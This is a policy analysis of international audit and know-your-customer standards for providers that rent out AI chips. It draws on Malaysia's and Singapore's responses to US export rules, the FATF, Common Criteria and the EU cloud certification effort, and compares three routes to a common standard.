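A provider that accepts 20% of disguised customers has an 89% chance of failing at least one of ten tests. If it accepts 5%, ten tests have only a 40% chance of catching it, and raising that to 90% takes 45 tests. Each test needs a company with a believable history, so running 45 a year for one provider is unrealistic. Testing can therefore expose careless providers but not small differences between good ones. The testers would also need legal protection for deliberately giving false information.

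Penetration tests need limits because an accident during one could stop a customer's training run. The auditors should agree on the limits with the provider and list them in the audit report. Otherwise a provider could exclude its management network, where a serious attacker might start.

### After a failed audit

The response should depend on what the auditors found. A provider with incomplete customer files could have 90 days to fix them. If a fault exposed model weights, the provider should tell the affected customers immediately and lose its certificate if it does not repair the fault within days. If chips are missing or the provider deliberately hid a customer, the auditor should report this to the authorities before telling the provider, because the provider may be involved.

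Withdrawing a certificate also hurts the provider's honest customers. A hospital, for example, may need months to move its work elsewhere, so existing customers should usually have time to leave while the provider accepts no new ones. The provider should be able to appeal, but the decision should be public during the appeal.

Malaysia offered a rough example in November 2026, after the US put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Tan (2026) reported in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* that Malaysia's investment agency planned to advise every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. The trade ministry added that, according to the agency's records, one of the seven was not an entity in Malaysia. The response was quick and covered every operator, but it was only advice, so operators' main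 reason to follow it is probably fear of losing American chips.

### Why one country's scheme leaks

If Malaysia enforced a strict standard and a neighbour did not, a barred company could rent from the neighbour. Tan of the Carnegie Endowment counts at least 11 state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. Chinese customers have also reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned compute in contracts of five to seven years. Commitments that large make it worthwhile for a customer to compare the rules in several countries.

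The number of chips that companies can rent by avoiding the standard depends on how many the lax country has. A company looking for 1,000 chips needs only one carelessly run data centre, but a company looking for 100,000 needs a country with a large industry. The standard would therefore be much less effective against small rentals than large ones. It could stop most very large rentals without every country joining, as long as the main host countries joined and exporters did not send large numbers of chips anywhere else.

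Mutual recognition means that each country accepts certificates issued in the others. It would need a shared minimum standard, a way for countries to inspect one another's auditors, and a duty to tell everyone quickly when a provider loses its certificate. Regulators would also need legal permission to share customers' records, which may be the hardest part, even between friendly governments. Singapore and the United States inspected Megaspeed together in June 2025, but *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry later complained of getting little American help with its own investigation.

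ITIF's *Technical and Legal Criteria for Assessing Cloud Trustworthiness* recommends that governments begin by comparing their cloud security rules to find the controls they share. A company could then use one audit in several countries. ITIF, a US think tank that receives money from technology companies, opposes judging providers by nationality. It would instead consider whether a provider's home country has independent courts, limits on government access to data, and rules that let companies publish how many government requests they receive.

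Those are better tests than a list of friendly countries, but a club of allies could not assume that its own members would pass them. ITIF points out that an Australian law lets the country's signals intelligence agency take control of a cloud provider as a last resort after a serious cyber incident. The United Kingdom prevents companies from publicising some official requests.

### The Financial Action Task Force

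The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose 40 recommendations on money laundering were one model for compute KYC, reviews governments rather than banks. A team of experts from other countries studies a country's laws, visits, and grades separately whether the laws match the recommendations and whether they achieve 11 results, such as convicting money launderers. Regional bodies extend the reviews to more than 200 countries and territories. The FATF updates two public lists three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix serious weaknesses, and the FATF calls for strong measures against those on the "black list" (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar).

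The FATF's lists have real force even though it cannot fine anyone. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The FATF put the United Arab Emirates on the grey list in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country tightened its supervision. That is encouraging for a compute standard, since the Emirates also want to host many American chips.

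The effect on crime is less impressive. By 2022 the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% ten years earlier, but most still achieved poor results. Many of the firms that asked for no identification in reply to the *Global Shell Games* emails were likewise in countries whose rules required it. A compute body that graded only laws would produce many new laws but might not change what providers do, so it should also grade the results of test purchases and chip counts.

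The FATF also treats powerful countries gently. Its 2016 review rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the owners of companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list. A compute body would face the same problem immediately, because an honest review of the United States would have to criticise the gap that § 744.24 leaves for chips inside the country. Other governments would watch closely to see whether the body did so.

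### The Common Criteria arrangement

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers security products such as smart cards and firewalls. A laboratory in one member country tests the product against agreed criteria, a government-backed body in that country issues a certificate, and the other members accept it. ITIF counts more than 31 member countries and calls the arrangement one of the few globally recognised schemes of its kind. Some members accept certificates but don't issue them. A country that wants to issue them must first let experts from other members watch it certify a product, and they repeat the check every few years. Malaysia and Singapore both issue certificates.

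However, members do not have to accept certificates at every assurance level, from 1 to 7. They originally accepted one another's certificates up to level 4. Members lowered the limit in 2014 after finding that laboratories in different countries were not doing comparable work at the higher levels. They now generally have to accept certificates only up to level 2, unless the product meets a set of requirements that members wrote together. A smaller group of European countries continued to accept higher levels among themselves.

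The same thing would probably happen with compute. Many countries might accept a foreign certificate for SL2 while only a few close partners accept one for SL4. That would be reasonable, because an agreement that covers a modest level properly is better than one that depends on trust its members don't have.

The comparison with smart cards is weakest after testing, because a smart card then stays the same while a data centre gets new chips, staff and customers every month. A country that accepted a data centre's foreign certificate would be relying on the other country to keep supervising the data centre for as long as the certificate lasted.

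### The EU's cloud certification scheme

The EU has spent six years on a common security certificate for cloud services (EUCS) and still doesn't have one. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published the first draft in December 2020. Later drafts reserved the highest level for providers with headquarters in the EU and protection from foreign laws, which would have excluded Amazon, Microsoft and Google from that level. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes one camp that wants data and headquarters in Europe and another that wants open markets and purely technical rules.

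Agence Europe's *Adoption of European Cyber Certification Scheme postponed once again* explains that national schemes should normally disappear once the EU scheme exists. This part of the law made compromise harder. France's own cloud certificate limits foreign ownership, and France could lose those limits if the EU adopted purely technical rules, so it had good reason to keep arguing. Approval of the EU scheme was on the agenda for an expert meeting on June 18, 2024, but the organisers withdrew it the weekend before.

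Both camps have serious arguments. Eurosmart's *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification* (2025), from a European security industry group, calls for a "High+" level because even a technically excellent provider may have to obey a foreign government. That is true, and an encryption audit would not reveal it. On the other side, ITIF cites an estimate that ownership and data location rules would cost EU economies between $31 billion and $659 billion a year in lost output. The wide range mostly shows that the cost depends on how many services the rules cover.

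In January 2026 the European Commission proposed separating technical certification from sovereignty. Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) says certificates would rely solely on technical criteria and leave out sovereignty requirements as far as possible. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity package questions answers* says that the new Cybersecurity Act and a separate Cloud and AI Development Act will deal with non-technical risks, and that work on the EUCS "will resume".

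The Commission proposed that second act on June 3, with four levels of sovereignty for cloud services. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that no American provider could legally meet them, because the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold abroad. This is probably an overstatement, at least for the lower levels, but the dispute clearly continues over a new law.

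In February 2026, Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026) still listed a final draft of the EUCS as pending, and there has been no sign of the scheme's adoption since. The only scheme the EU had adopted under its 2019 law was the one based on Common Criteria, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*. The EU did not adopt that scheme until January 2024, even though it had a working international model to copy.

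The EU's experience strongly suggests that a security certificate for compute should exclude ownership requirements from the start. It also suggests that the certificate should not override national rules, because a government will accept a common certificate more readily if it can keep its own extra conditions for its hospitals and ministries.

### Who is writing common rules

Several organisations have published something relevant, but none has written rules for renting out AI chips.

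The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on data centre buildings, ISO/IEC 22237, which includes physical security. In 2025 they also published ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence of companies that audit AI management systems. It could be a useful model for choosing compute auditors, though its subject is how organisations manage AI. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a general security framework for cloud computing, X.1601, which dates from 2014, when few people thought of the cloud as a way to obtain controlled chips.

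The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has a declaration on when governments may access personal data held by companies. A club could use it to judge what host governments are allowed to do. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI covers securing model weights, but it is not aimed mainly at compute providers. ITIF wanted the G7 to set up a group at the OECD on criteria for trusted clouds. The OECD seems a sensible place to work on the parts about government access.

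Industry groups have worked on narrower problems. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others signed the Trusted Cloud Principles, which mostly concern how governments request customers' data. The Open Compute Project, whose members design data centre hardware, runs a programme in which approved laboratories review the built-in software of servers and chips. A compute standard could adopt those reviews almost unchanged.

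The closest US-led partnership is Pax Silica, a December 2025 declaration on AI supply chains. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. It states broad aims, such as protecting sensitive technology, but sets no audit rules. It didn't protect Singapore from the five-country licence requirement 11 months later, so other governments may wonder what they would gain by signing.

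### What governments have said

The United States has acted mostly through its own export rules and separate deals with host countries, and has not proposed an international audit body. Its position in November amounted to requiring licences first and discussing the details with other governments afterwards.

Malaysia's public response was cooperative. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply and the government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements. He also wanted Washington to clarify the rules on serving third parties. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and added, "We cannot simply accuse." *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain,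 2026) reports that Malaysia is reviewing chip shipments with help from customs. iNews24, a Korean news site citing Reuters, says the government is also considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of powerful chips. Such a law would matter more than the advice to operators, because Malaysian inspectors could enforce it.

Singapore wants to keep what its ministers call "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. The government said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports. Singapore and the US have since agreed to follow up on arrangements for access, but no terms are public (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Digital minister Josephine Teo has gone furthest towards a common approach. She compared AI with aviation, where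 international bodies set safety standards, and suggested that "a coalition of the willing" could start (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). Teo was talking about managing AI risks in general, for example by reporting safety incidents, so this is not yet a proposal for data centres.

Thailand seems concerned about competition. The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), a Thai press report rather than a government statement, warns that the exemption for American companies could give them an advantage over other operators in Thailand. Indonesia and Brazil are in the same position, but clear public statements from them are harder to find.

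The Gulf governments of the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have shown their position mainly by signing agreements that accept American security conditions in return for chips. The details of these agreements are mostly secret. The three governments have less reason than Malaysia to want a common standard, because they already have access that their competitors lack. A published standard could still help them by giving customers and lenders more than a private promise that their sites are secure.

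The EU wants to depend less on foreign providers. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the new law, while others, mostly outside the EU, complain that it discriminates. The Commission's research centre defines digital sovereignty as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". A US-written standard would fit the goal of openness better than the goal of independence.

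China objects to American controls and has retaliated against them. When the US extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China's commerce ministry restricted exports of rare earths, as Tan's Carnegie article recounts. Both sides then suspended their measures. China has also presented itself as a supporter of common rules. In July 2025 it published a plan for global AI governance calling for unified standards for computing power, and proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation. Those standards would probably aim to make systems work together, since China has little interest in helping others identify Chinese customers. China also restricts foreign companies from renting out infrastructure at home, which weakens its complaints about exclusion.

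### Three routes to a common standard

The first route is for the US to put audit requirements into its chip licences and let other countries follow. The second is for a group of allied states to agree on a standard and accept one another's certificates. The third is an open standard that any country can help write and adopt. Legitimacy here means that the people who have to follow the rules accept the rule-maker's right to make them.

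| | US licence condition | Club of allied states | Open international standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Weeks or months | Probably one to two years | Three years or more |
| **Coverage** | Most advanced chips outside the US | Members, and the countries they supply | Any country that adopts it, but none has to |
| **Legitimacy** | Low abroad | Good among members, lower elsewhere | Highest |

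The licence route is the only one that has produced binding rules, and it did so quickly. But Tan notes that, according to the US Government Accountability Office, checking hardware shipments already stretches BIS, so it would struggle to audit thousands of customers as well. Licensing also burdens people who had no say in the rules. Banking executives told Teoh (2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*) that lenders had held up about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres even before the rule appeared.

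The exemption for American companies does the most damage to the rule's legitimacy, because foreign governments can see it as trade protection. BIS could fix much of this by offering the same exemption to any data centre that passed an independent audit, whoever owned it. American companies would lose an advantage, but the rule would reward the behaviour it is supposed to encourage, and local providers would have a reason to pay for the audit.

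A club of countries would be slower but could share the work of inspecting. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule offered a possible starting point, a group of 18 allies and partners that could receive advanced chips without individual licences, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce issues export controls on advanced computing chips* explains. The US chose the members by name. It included only 10 of the 27 EU countries, although companies move goods freely within the EU, and left out Singapore and all the Gulf states. A club with those members would have excluded most of the places where diversion was a worry.

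A better club would publish its entry conditions and admit any country that met them. Malaysia could join after passing its inspection law and letting foreign experts watch its auditors at work. Members might bend the conditions for friends and invent reasons to refuse rivals. The FATF's treatment of the United States suggests that some of this would happen, but publishing the conditions would at least make it visible.

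An open standard would be the easiest for Brazil or Indonesia to accept, because they could help write it. It would also be the slowest. The EU's six years on one cloud certificate show how long agreement can take, even among countries that share a parliament and court. The text might also end up too vague to audit. And because a standard isn't binding by itself, a licence condition or national law would still have to require providers to follow it.

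The routes can support one another. The US could begin by accepting independent audits for licences, a club of countries could turn the audit rules into a shared text, and ISO could later take over the chapters on buildings, staff and networks. This order would help because a text that several countries have already used is easier to standardise than a new idea. But everyone could stop after the first step, because it already gives the US most of what it wants.

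### Whether it can be global without China

Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of the world's AI compute is outside China. A standard that excludes China could cover nearly all of that compute, which would make it much harder for a barred company to rent what it needs. Calling the standard global would be misleading, because it would belong to one group of countries and be aimed partly at another. "Allied" or "multilateral" would be more accurate, and supporters would not have to defend the word "global".

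China need not be excluded from every part. It belongs to the FATF, and a Chinese official was the FATF's president in 2019 and 2020. China and the United States also both belong to the UN's aviation agency, which audits governments' safety oversight and fits Teo's comparison well. Those bodies work because their members largely want the same results: all want to prevent plane crashes, and nearly all want to stop drug money. But the US wants to keep large amounts of compute away from Chinese companies, and China won't share that aim however the rules are worded.

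The United States and China share an interest in stopping criminals from renting chips for cyberattacks and thieves from copying their companies' models. A global standard could cover both problems and require checks against the United Nations sanctions lists, which China has helped to write. Countries would still add their own lists of barred customers, and the American list would include most large Chinese developers.

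Inspection would be the main obstacle. Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, so a foreign auditor could not promise to report what it found. China could reasonably ask whether the US would let Chinese experts inspect a data centre in Texas. Until both governments are willing to allow such inspections, Chinese and American providers could follow the same standard, but neither government would have much reason to trust the other's certificates.
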